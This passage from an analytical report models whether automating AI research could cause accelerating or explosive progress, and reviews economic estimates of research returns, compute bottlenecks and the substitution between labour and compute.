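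This objection matters for the mathematics but is only mildly reassuring in practice, because growth can still be fast with a minimum generation time. If $E = 1.2$ and each round doubles efficiency but takes at least a month, the limit makes no difference for the first 18 doublings, which take about seven years and improve efficiency about 260,000-fold. After that, efficiency doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold a year. Ord sketches a similar path, in which growth at human speed accelerates, then becomes steady exponential growth at machine speed, and finally plateaus. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

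*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a continuous model that has a delay in the loop. Let $R$ be the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which research gets harder. If capability moves slightly ahead of its expected path, its lead grows at a rate of roughly

$$\frac{h(R-1)}{1 + hR\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the delay and $h$ depends on the pace of development and on how quickly research gets harder. With $h = 1$ per year and $R = 1.2$, the lead grows by 20% a year if there is no delay and by 12.5% if the delay is six months. The delay slows the growth but leaves the threshold at $R = 1$. Passing the threshold means only that the loop amplifies small gains around the current path, and total capability need not keep growing indefinitely.

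### More tasks or cheaper work

Jones's equation treats research labour as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a very good one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible for AI research. No number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Similarly, many copies of a weak model may not match a strong one.

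Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is the amount of work that a unit of compute does on those tasks and, unusually, includes doing the same task better. Since the tasks depend on each other, doing much more of one can only partly make up for doing little of another.

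Tasks that only people can do eventually limit how much greater AI efficiency alone can speed up research. In the extreme case, where a project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, Amdahl's law applies to research as it does to parallel processors. If AI does 90% of the tasks instantly and for free, the project goes at most ten times as fast, and this limit rises only if AI learns to do more of the tasks.

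Improvements in capability alone can't keep the feedback loop accelerating if the number of chips is fixed, because the supply of research labour is limited. A company with 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000 has the labour of 2,000 researchers, no matter how many kinds of task the AI can do. When the AI learns new tasks, the same chips are spread over more work. For the loop to keep accelerating without more chips, the AI has to become more efficient, so that each chip does more research.

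The model thus has two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration:

$$\lambda\eta > \beta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda\mu > (1-\sigma)\beta$$

For each 1% rise in the general level of AI technology, efficiency rises by $\eta$ percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by $\mu$ percent. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, $\sigma$, lies between 0 and 1 here, where 0 means that tasks are needed in fixed proportions. The harder it is to substitute one task for another, the faster the human share has to shrink. Both conditions must hold, and Tadepalli's calibration suggests that the efficiency condition is more likely to fail.

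Surprisingly, the loop in this model can accelerate forever without full automation. People always keep some tasks, but these don't hold back the rest if their share shrinks fast enough. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, which may be the most important bottleneck. It also has no generation time, so the conditions for acceleration are the same as those for infinite growth, and Ord's objection applies.

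### Narrow acceleration

An AI system could get rapidly better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues represent this by separating narrow capability, the ability to find algorithmic improvements, from broad capability, the ability to do work that is valuable in the wider economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so it is the only one that appears in the condition for accelerating efficiency.

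Faster growth in efficiency accelerates broad capability only if enough of the gain passes through to it. The growth rate of broad capability equals the growth rate of efficiency multiplied by the elasticity of broad capability with respect to efficiency. Suppose efficiency growth rises from 20% to 40% a year while this elasticity falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Growth in broad capability then falls from about 10% to about 8% a year, so people who use AI for other work see progress slow down even though AI research is accelerating.

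Such a fall is plausible because the best opportunities for automatic improvement are in areas where a computer can check answers with little computation. These areas include algorithm design and much of programming and mathematics, so narrow progress could still be very valuable. Progress in other areas might depend on data that better algorithms don't supply. Cunningham and colleagues think that a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

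A narrow system trying to raise a benchmark score might, however, discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples or to keep learning after release. Either discovery could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. So even if AI transforms its own research but little else for a while, that would be only weak evidence that its effects will stay confined to AI research.

### Growth spurts

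AI is also likely to help more with some parts of model development than with others. Suppose training needs two processes, with efficiencies $A_1$ and $A_2$, and AI improves only the second. If their compute costs add up, overall efficiency is given by

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

If the first process uses 10 units of compute and the second uses 90, making the second ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 19. Another tenfold improvement cuts it to 10.9. Improving the second process alone can never bring the total below 10, so Amdahl's law again limits the overall gain to tenfold.

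The acceleration ends well before that limit. A 1% improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by only $w$ percent, where $w$ is that process's share of the total cost. As the process gets cheaper, $w$ shrinks and the loop weakens. To put invented numbers on it, let the self-feedback term for the second process be 0.5, and suppose that 1% more overall efficiency speeds up research on it by 1.4%. Overall efficiency then accelerates as long as

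$$0.5 + 1.4w - (1-w) > 1$$

The subtracted term accounts for the diminishing importance of further gains in the second process. At the start, $w$ is 0.9 and the left side is 1.66, well above the threshold. The two sides become equal when $w$ has fallen to 0.625. By then the total cost is about 27 units, so the acceleration has lasted for a gain of less than fourfold. A single measurement at the start would have shown strong self-sustaining acceleration, but not that it was about to end.

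A spurt can also end because the part that AI improves has limited room for improvement. If the low-level code for a training run already uses the chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency, perfect code can only double that efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still have much more room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where testing an idea takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture. A new spurt can begin whenever AI becomes good at improving the part that was limiting progress.

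### The loop through money

In all the models so far, compute is fixed or comes from outside the loop. But better AI models bring in more revenue, which developers can spend on chips and data. Chips bought with that revenue are part of the loop, so growth that depends on them can still be self-sustaining.

Let $Y$ be income, $T$ training compute, $D$ data, and $K$ the compute that researchers and AI agents use to look for better algorithms. If spending on compute and data rises in proportion to income, Cunningham and colleagues' condition becomes

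$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}} + \varepsilon_{Y,C}\,(\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D}) + \frac{\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\varepsilon_{Y,C}\,\varepsilon_{\dot{A},K}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}} > 1$$

The first term is the software loop, which on its own gives the earlier condition, rearranged. The second is the loop in which capability earns money that pays for bigger training runs and more data. In the third, the money pays for more experiments and more AI researchers. If capability earned nothing, $\varepsilon_{Y,C}$ would be zero and only the software loop would remain.

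In the fading loop from before, where $E$ was 0.8, the first term is $0.4/0.6$, or about 0.67. Suppose that 1% more capability brings in 0.4% more income, that 1% more training compute raises capability by 0.5%, that 1% more data raises it by 0.3%, and that 1% more research compute speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.3%. The second term is then 0.32 and the third 0.1, for a total of about 1.09. The software loop alone would fade, but the whole system accelerates. If 1% more capability brought in only 0.2% more income, the total would be about 0.88 and the whole system would fade too.

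$Y$ can stand for the output of the whole economy or the revenue of one company. The company-level feedback loop is already operating, and it could speed up AI progress even while AI has little effect on the whole economy. Modeling the loop this way assumes that a growing company can buy more chips without raising their price, which is less plausible for a very large buyer or for many companies at once.

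*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies the general case, in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. In a hypothetical economy with only two sectors, software and chips, a 1% gain in either technology might raise its own rate of improvement by 0.6% and the other's by 0.5%. Neither sector would accelerate alone, because 0.6% is below the threshold of 1%. But if both technologies rise by 1% together, each improves 1.1% faster, which is above the threshold. With many sectors, this combined strength is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of elasticities, and growth accelerates if it is above 1.

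In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if tasks are automated fast enough. The simulation shows that a little automation in other sectors can matter a lot, but the six-year figure is hard to treat as a forecast because some of these loops run through physical production, where generation times are long and Ord's objection is strongest.

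An earlier, non-mathematical piece, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, gives rough, judgement-based odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself once AI can do the research: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. If these are roughly right, the software loop could run fastest but is the least likely to sustain itself, while progress in the other two is delayed by the need to build factories.

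### What the models cannot show

The condition $E > 1$ describes a loop at one moment, but $E can change. It can start high and then fall, as in the growth-spurt example, or it can rise, for instance when models become able to do a kind of research they couldn't do before. Ord notes that whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole future course of the loop. Without strong assumptions about that course, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion. A value of $E$ above 1 is still evidence for an explosion, but Ord suggests also tracking how $E$ changes and how far the generation time can fall.

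$E$ is especially difficult to measure near the threshold of 1. If the first doubling again takes one year, efficiency rises about 26-fold in five years when $E = 0.95$ and 42-fold when $E = 1.05$. Current estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by far more than this, so nobody could reliably tell the two cases apart. But after a little over 29 years, the equation gives a gain of about 1.5 million-fold in the first case and an infinite gain in the second. Even the first gain would be enormous, so it seems unwise to let much depend on whether the estimate of $E$ is above or below 1.

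The equations also contain no ceiling unless someone adds one. With $E = 0.8$, growth keeps slowing but never stops, while real progress might stop at the limits of current chips, neural networks or available data. The models show whether growth accelerates for given elasticities, but not how far it will go.

The meaning of "infinite" also depends on the measure. If a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes until it makes none, its average time between mistakes goes to infinity, but its success rate only reaches 100%. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between mistakes. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test set, but the system could still be poor at learning new things or at original work. Similarly, unlimited effective compute might not produce skill in areas where answers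 can't be scored automatically.

The most uncertain number in the basic model is $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}$, the effect of capability on research. It depends on how much extra intelligence helps with AI research and on how AI systems differ from human researchers, both of which are poorly understood. Cunningham and colleagues hope that experiments and company data can measure it without a full theory of either. The difficulty of finding new ideas is easier to study, because records of past research show how much effort went into earlier improvements.

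## Historical data on whether improvements get harder to find

To estimate how quickly ideas get harder to find, economists compare how fast a technology improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. In Jones's equation, efficiency grows at the rate $\delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$. If this rate stays constant while research effort rises, the extra effort must be just offsetting the growing difficulty. With $g_A$ for the growth rate of efficiency and $g_L$ for that of research effort, this means that $\lambda g_L = \beta g_A$, or

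$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_L}$$

The ratio $r$ is the *returns to research*. If efficiency doubles every year and research effort doubles every two years, $r$ is 2.

A fully automated software loop accelerates only if $\lambda > \beta$, or equivalently $r > 1$. Records of human research could therefore indicate in advance whether such a loop would accelerate, if adding AI researchers works much like adding human ones.

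### Falling research productivity

The best-known study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), defines research productivity as a growth rate divided by the number of researchers who produced it, and finds it falling in every area it examines. Thorstad's figure of eighteen times as much research for each doubling of chip density comes from this work. The 2017 version reports that chip density kept growing by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for progress against cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the companies sampled.

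Bloom and colleagues found that US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while the growth rate of productivity had fallen by a little under half, so research productivity for the whole economy had fallen 41-fold. They checked the whole economy because research productivity there could hold steady even if each technology runs into diminishing returns, as long as people keep inventing new ones, as when electric power followed steam.

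Research productivity can fall even when $r$ is above 1. For chips, dividing 35% by 6.8% gives an $r$ of about 5. In the US economy, productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 and research effort by 5.15%, so $r$ is about 0.27. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but a feedback loop would accelerate with the chip industry's returns and fade with those of the whole economy.

The evidence that the researchers caused the growth is also weaker than it looks. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed the data for the US economy. Research effort and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for separating $\lambda$ from $\beta$. They couldn't rule out, at the usual significance level, that research effort had no effect. Research presumably has some effect, so a likely explanation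 is that spending on "intellectual property products", which includes films and music, is a poor measure of research effort.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves made a version of this objection about AI before most of these estimates existed. Their 2011 article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, replied to Ray Kurzweil's prediction that machine intelligence would vastly exceed human intelligence by about 2045. Their main argument, which Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, was that as scientists understand a natural system more deeply, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it, so progress slows. They called this the "complexity brake".

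Allen and Greaves applied the complexity brake mainly to the brain. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, their article argued that human-level AI would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate one, or an equivalent built from scratch. Developers have since made a great deal of progress building AI from scratch without understanding the brain in detail, so the complexity brake on neuroscience has mattered less than Allen and Greaves expected.

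The general mechanism has better support. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors were getting their first patents at later ages and working in larger teams, apparently because they had more to learn before they could contribute. AI could avoid repeating some of this learning because trained models can be copied, but copying doesn't help if the remaining problems are themselves harder.

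### Estimates for software

Software has often had better returns than the economy as a whole. Erdil and colleagues estimated $r$ in five fields:

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ | Uncertainty | Simple ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, from limited practice | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 4.2 |
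| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |

The ranges in the first four rows are 90% intervals. For each of these fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for progress, an average over a period of four to 21 years. They measured research effort by counting the people who published papers on the subject. Computer vision became twice as efficient every nine months and linear programming only about every six years, but the number of people publishing on linear programming also grew much more slowly, which is why the two values of $r$ are fairly close.

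With so little data, the results depend partly on the analysis's starting assumptions. The initial 90% range for $r$ ran from about 0.03 to 37, and a single observation narrowed it a lot. But one observation can't show whether Jones's equation fits the field.

The chess data are much better, with 255 measurements of the open-source program Stockfish between 2013 and 2024. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23%, so the simple ratio is 2.4. Fitting the whole equation to the data gives only 0.83, which is slightly below the threshold of 1 but still compatible with it. The estimates differ because growth hadn't settled into the steady state that the simple ratio requires. The tests are also closer to experimental compute than to staff, so even the fitted $r$ isn't quite the one that matters for AI researchers.

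Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, applies these results to AI. They give most weight to computer vision, and add that a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI suggested $r$ is at least as high for language models. For algorithms in general, they compare a median efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an $r$ of around 4, an estimate they call especially rough.

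Eth and Davidson then raise their best guess to between 1 and 4, because the computer vision figure covers only training efficiency. It leaves out improvements made after pretraining and the new abilities that better training makes possible. They lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop with fixed hardware, since past researchers had more chips to experiment with every year.

The pace of progress varies widely across that range. Suppose AI automates the research and the first doubling in software takes a month. In their model, if $r$ is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55 and 74 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in the first year, but progress keeps slowing. If $r$ is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

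### From returns to a forecast

Davidson and Thomas Houlden turned this into a forecast about four months later, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They again start from computer vision and make adjustments step by step.

| Adjustment | Estimate of $r$ afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (computer vision) | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
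| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer exploit each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The upward adjustments nearly triple the estimate, and the downward ones lower it by a larger factor. Each requires considerable judgement. The first doubling, for example, is a compromise between a factor of about 1.7, estimated from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, estimated from studies of human productivity. Without that doubling, the final figure would be about 0.6 and the loop would fade. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress initially accelerates.

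Their simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. They assume that this makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They hold compute fixed and assume that software can improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before it reaches its limits. They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in under one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten.

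These odds apply only if AI has automated the research and no one pauses for safety checks. The years are years of total AI progress at recent rates, half of which they attribute to compute. Three years of total progress from software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software progress at the recent rate, and ten years requires twenty.

The historical estimate of $r$ may not affect the odds much. If software progress kept its initial speed for a year, it would have to be 6 times as fast as before to produce three years of progress and 20 times as fast to produce ten. Under the assumed range of initial speed-ups, the chances of reaching those speeds are about 60% and 17%, almost the same as in the full simulation. The loop accelerates in some runs and slows in others, and these effects seem to roughly cancel out. At the central values, each doubling takes only about 3% less time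 than the one before. So most of the speed comes from the initial speed-up, which Davidson and Houlden estimated from surveys, a simple economic model and other people's forecasts.

The assumed limits are also uncertain. Davidson and Houlden reached them by guessing how much less efficiently AI learns than a person, and then how much more efficiently than a person any system could learn. Ege Erdil, who led the work behind the estimates they build on, is more sceptical. In a 2025 piece they cite, he and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one factor of ten. Davidson and Houlden don't put much faith in their specific numbers.

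### A calibration for current AI

Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the loop is already strong enough today, while people still do much of the research. Their measure of research effort, $R$, combines staff, AI agents and compute for experiments. With this measure, they rearrange the condition for self-sustaining acceleration into a product of three numbers:

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

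Capability, $C$, is scaled so that $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is roughly the percentage by which research effort rises when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

For $r$, they use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Staff and compute for experiments have each roughly tripled each year too, so research effort tripled however one weights them. This gives

$$r = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3} = 1$$

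For $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, they use the finding that 1% more training compute goes with about 0.065 more index points, and assume that 1% more algorithmic efficiency does the same. On their scale this is an elasticity of 6.5. Acceleration then requires

$$\varepsilon_{R,C} > \frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} \approx 0.15$$

With fixed compute, gaining one index point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. If $r$ is 1, researchers then need about 15% more effort to keep improving efficiency at the same pace. The loop therefore accelerates only if each additional index point increases research effort by more than about 15%.

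To see whether current models do, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI made little difference to engineers' productivity at the start of this period. By the end, Anthropic staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over 16 points, this is

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

or about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, the uplift would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

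The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their uplift, and making people four times as productive doesn't quadruple research effort if the work also needs compute. If staff account for half of research effort, a fourfold uplift only doubles it, and the figure falls to about 4% per point. The calculation also combines Opus 4.8's score with an uplift from Anthropic's report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

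But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise because each generation of models has raised research productivity by more than the last. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised it much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, models that could hardly help with research. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If the whole fourfold uplift had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure would be about 17% per point, above the threshold.

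The threshold also depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, and published estimates vary. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

| Algorithmic efficiency grows each year by a factor of | Returns to research | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 7% |

All four growth rates come from studies that Cunningham and colleagues list. The highest, a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, covers everything developers do to improve a model, not only pretraining. If it is right, even 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The calibration is therefore decent evidence that the loop isn't far above the threshold, but weak evidence that it is below it.

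### Problems with the method

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ so much partly because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers usually calculate how much of a gain in capability came from more training compute and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Any error in the compute calculation therefore distorts the estimate for algorithms, and companies have published little about their training compute since 2024. Some algorithmic gains also appear only in large training runs, so a single number for efficiency can be misleading.

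The choice of method can even move a field's estimate across the threshold. For image recognition, OpenAI measured how much less compute it took to reach a fixed level of performance, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to many systems and found a doubling time of nine months. With the same growth in the number of researchers, using 16 months instead of nine lowers $r$ from 1.4 to about 0.8.

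Research effort is at least as hard to measure, and its growth rate depends on who is counted. The developers of one chess program are a much smaller group than everyone who works on game-playing AI, and in a young field the smaller group usually grows faster because it starts from almost nothing. Bloom and colleagues gave up on studying the falling price of light because they couldn't construct a measure that included all the work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs behind it. For AI companies, outsiders mostly know total headcount, which includes people who do no research. Estimates of its growth range from twofold to threefold a year. If efficiency triples each year and staff is the only input, $r$ is 1.6 with twofold growth and 1 with threefold growth.

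Even with perfect measurements, a correlation between effort and progress could be misleading, because fast progress may attract researchers to a field as well as result from their work. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this in the chess data and didn't find one.

Compute is a further problem because it grew along with the number of researchers. If staff and experiments contribute equally, doubling the staff alone raises research effort by only about 41%. The returns to adding AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips are then half the returns to adding both. In Davidson and Houlden's central case, $r$ is 1.2 with compute fixed and would be 2.4 if both inputs grew. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments of a given size, so the same chips can run more of them. The historical data can't show how much this would help, because the number of chips grew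 throughout the years the AI estimates cover.

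## Evidence on whether computing power or data would stop the loop

If the supply of chips is fixed, the software loop depends on how far extra AI researchers can substitute for extra compute. Sceptics think they can't substitute for much, because testing new ideas requires experiments that use compute. Once AI plans and codes every experiment as well as possible, another million AI researchers may have little to do. Progress would then slow as each new idea took more experiments to find.

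*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes an extreme version of the compute bottleneck. In its model, compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress, so extra AI labour adds nothing. This assumption is partly for simplicity. Most sceptics would accept that extra labour helps up to a point, and disagree with their opponents about where that point is.

### The ceiling on a fixed stock of chips

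Tom Davidson states the objection more precisely in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is compute, $L$ is research labour (human or AI), and $\alpha$ is the weight on compute. The exponent $\rho$ describes how well one input can replace the other, and corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$. If $\rho$ is negative, $\sigma$ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits how much progress more of the other can bring.

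Suppose $K = 1$ and the inputs have equal weight, so $\alpha = 0.5$. If $\rho$ is negative, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and $Y$ can never rise above $0.5^{1/\rho}$. When $\rho = -0.5$, the ceiling is $0.5^{-2} = 4$.

| $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
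| -0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| -0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

These ceilings limit the speed of progress, not how capable AI can become. At 32 times the present pace, a year of software progress would take about 11 days, although progress would still slow as ideas got harder to find.

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of $\rho$ for other industries run from about -1.2 to -0.15, which gives ceilings from about 2 to 100. Researchers at Epoch AI had used an estimate from US manufacturing, $\sigma = 0.7$, which implies a ceiling of about 6. The ceiling also depends on the weights. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending at OpenAI. If $\alpha$ is two thirds, the ceiling for $\rho = -0.2$ falls from 32 to about 8.

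Estimates of $\rho$ from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold, while a software loop could change it by a factor of thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers rather than of making workers smarter or faster at thinking. Estimates over longer periods tend to put $\rho$ closer to zero. This may be because companies need time to reorganize around a new mix of inputs, which fast AI researchers might do in weeks.

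These are good reasons to distrust the economic estimates, but most of them only make $\rho$ more uncertain. Davidson expects a high ceiling mainly because he judges, partly from conversations with AI researchers, that a maximum speed-up below tenfold is implausible. He thinks $\rho$ is most likely between -0.2 and 0. As the table shows, the exact value within this range matters little until labour has grown a great deal.

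### What four developers' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ for AI research itself. They use Jones's equation with the CES function as the measure of research effort, and ask what happens once AI can replace human researchers on a fixed stock of chips. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the condition for explosive growth is $\lambda > \beta$, the same as if compute didn't matter. If $\sigma$ is below 1, growth explodes only if ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

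If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but only labour's share of research effort counts. Ho and Whitfill set compute's share at two thirds, which cuts the returns to research to a third. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of $r$ in three areas of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. Dividing these by three gives about 0.4 to 0.6, so the loop would fade.

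Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If compute's share of a company's budget rose anyway, the company was apparently using compute in place of people. This method gives $\sigma = 2.58$, which means labour and compute are strong substitutes.

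They then repeated the analysis on the assumption that researchers need *near-frontier* experiments, which are close in size to the company's largest training runs. This gave $\sigma = -0.10$. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

The two analyses use the same spending data but give opposite answers because one counts units of compute and the other counts near-frontier experiments. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and a company buys 100 times as much of it per researcher. Measured in compute, $\sigma$ is 2, and researchers and compute look easy to substitute for each other. But if the company's largest models now take 1,000 times as much compute to train, a near-frontier experiment costs 100 times as much relative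 to wages, and the company runs a tenth as many per researcher. The number of experiments falls by much less than their relative price rises, so $\sigma$ is 0.5 and experiments look hard to replace.

Some statistical evidence supports the second analysis. If only the raw amount of compute mattered, adding the size of the largest training runs to the calculation shouldn't change the estimate much, but it changes it enormously. However, the second analysis depends more than the first on a weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it to a third of training compute for every company and every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

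The one-third ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, and it is hard to reconcile with later work. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute that year, with only 9.6% going to the final training runs of released models. By that measure, research used about nine times as much compute as final training, rather than a third as much. If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the estimate of $\sigma$ wouldn't change, but a ratio that changed over time could badly distort it.

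Whitfill and Wu later re-estimated the first version after a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. The original calculation had understated how fast research compute was getting cheaper, because better algorithms, like better chips, reduce the cost of experiments. Correcting for this, on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, lowers $\sigma$ from 2.58 to 0.89. With equal weights, that implies a ceiling of roughly 300-fold. But the standard error is 0.10. Lowering $\sigma$ by that much reduces the ceiling to about 14-fold, and raising $\sigma$ by the same amount practically removes it.

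The same correction helps the case for a software loop. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given quality. Both inputs in the CES formula then double, so research effort doubles whatever $\sigma$ is. The condition for acceleration is again $\lambda > \beta$, even if labour and compute are strict complements. This argument holds only if researchers can keep learning from experiments that use less and less compute. If each useful experiment has to take, say, 1% of the company's chips, better algorithms don't increase the number it can run at once, and compute again caps research effort.

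### Whether AI could get more out of each experiment

Davidson expects AI researchers to run smaller experiments, choose them better and write more efficient code for them. He also argues that near-frontier experiments aren't necessary. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it apparently didn't.

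This argument is strong if algorithmic progress was steady for reasons other than the growth of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give reasons to doubt that. An earlier study estimated that better methods made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without many of the improvements from those years, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

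Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help more in larger training runs. The bigger one is the move from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the gap was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's training runs. The other change is a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Measured logarithmically, the two changes make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues can account for at 2023 scale.

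Efficiency can appear to improve steadily even when nobody is discovering anything new. If developers train ever larger Transformers of the same design, their efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. The past decade's steady gains may therefore come partly from larger training runs making better use of a few old ideas, and that part would not continue on a fixed stock of chips.

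The results also make small experiments look less reliable. A method that will matter greatly at large scale may look unremarkable or even harmful in a small test. The rule for dividing compute that researchers published in 2020 recommended too little data, partly because they had derived it from models that were too small.

But Gundlach and colleagues also provide some evidence for Davidson's side. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, but by training models of several sizes they could still see that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. AI researchers could test every new idea the same way, though this is easier in hindsight, when one knows which design won and how to tune it. The small models are also a weakness of the study, since its figures for 2023 are extrapolations to training runs far larger than any it included.

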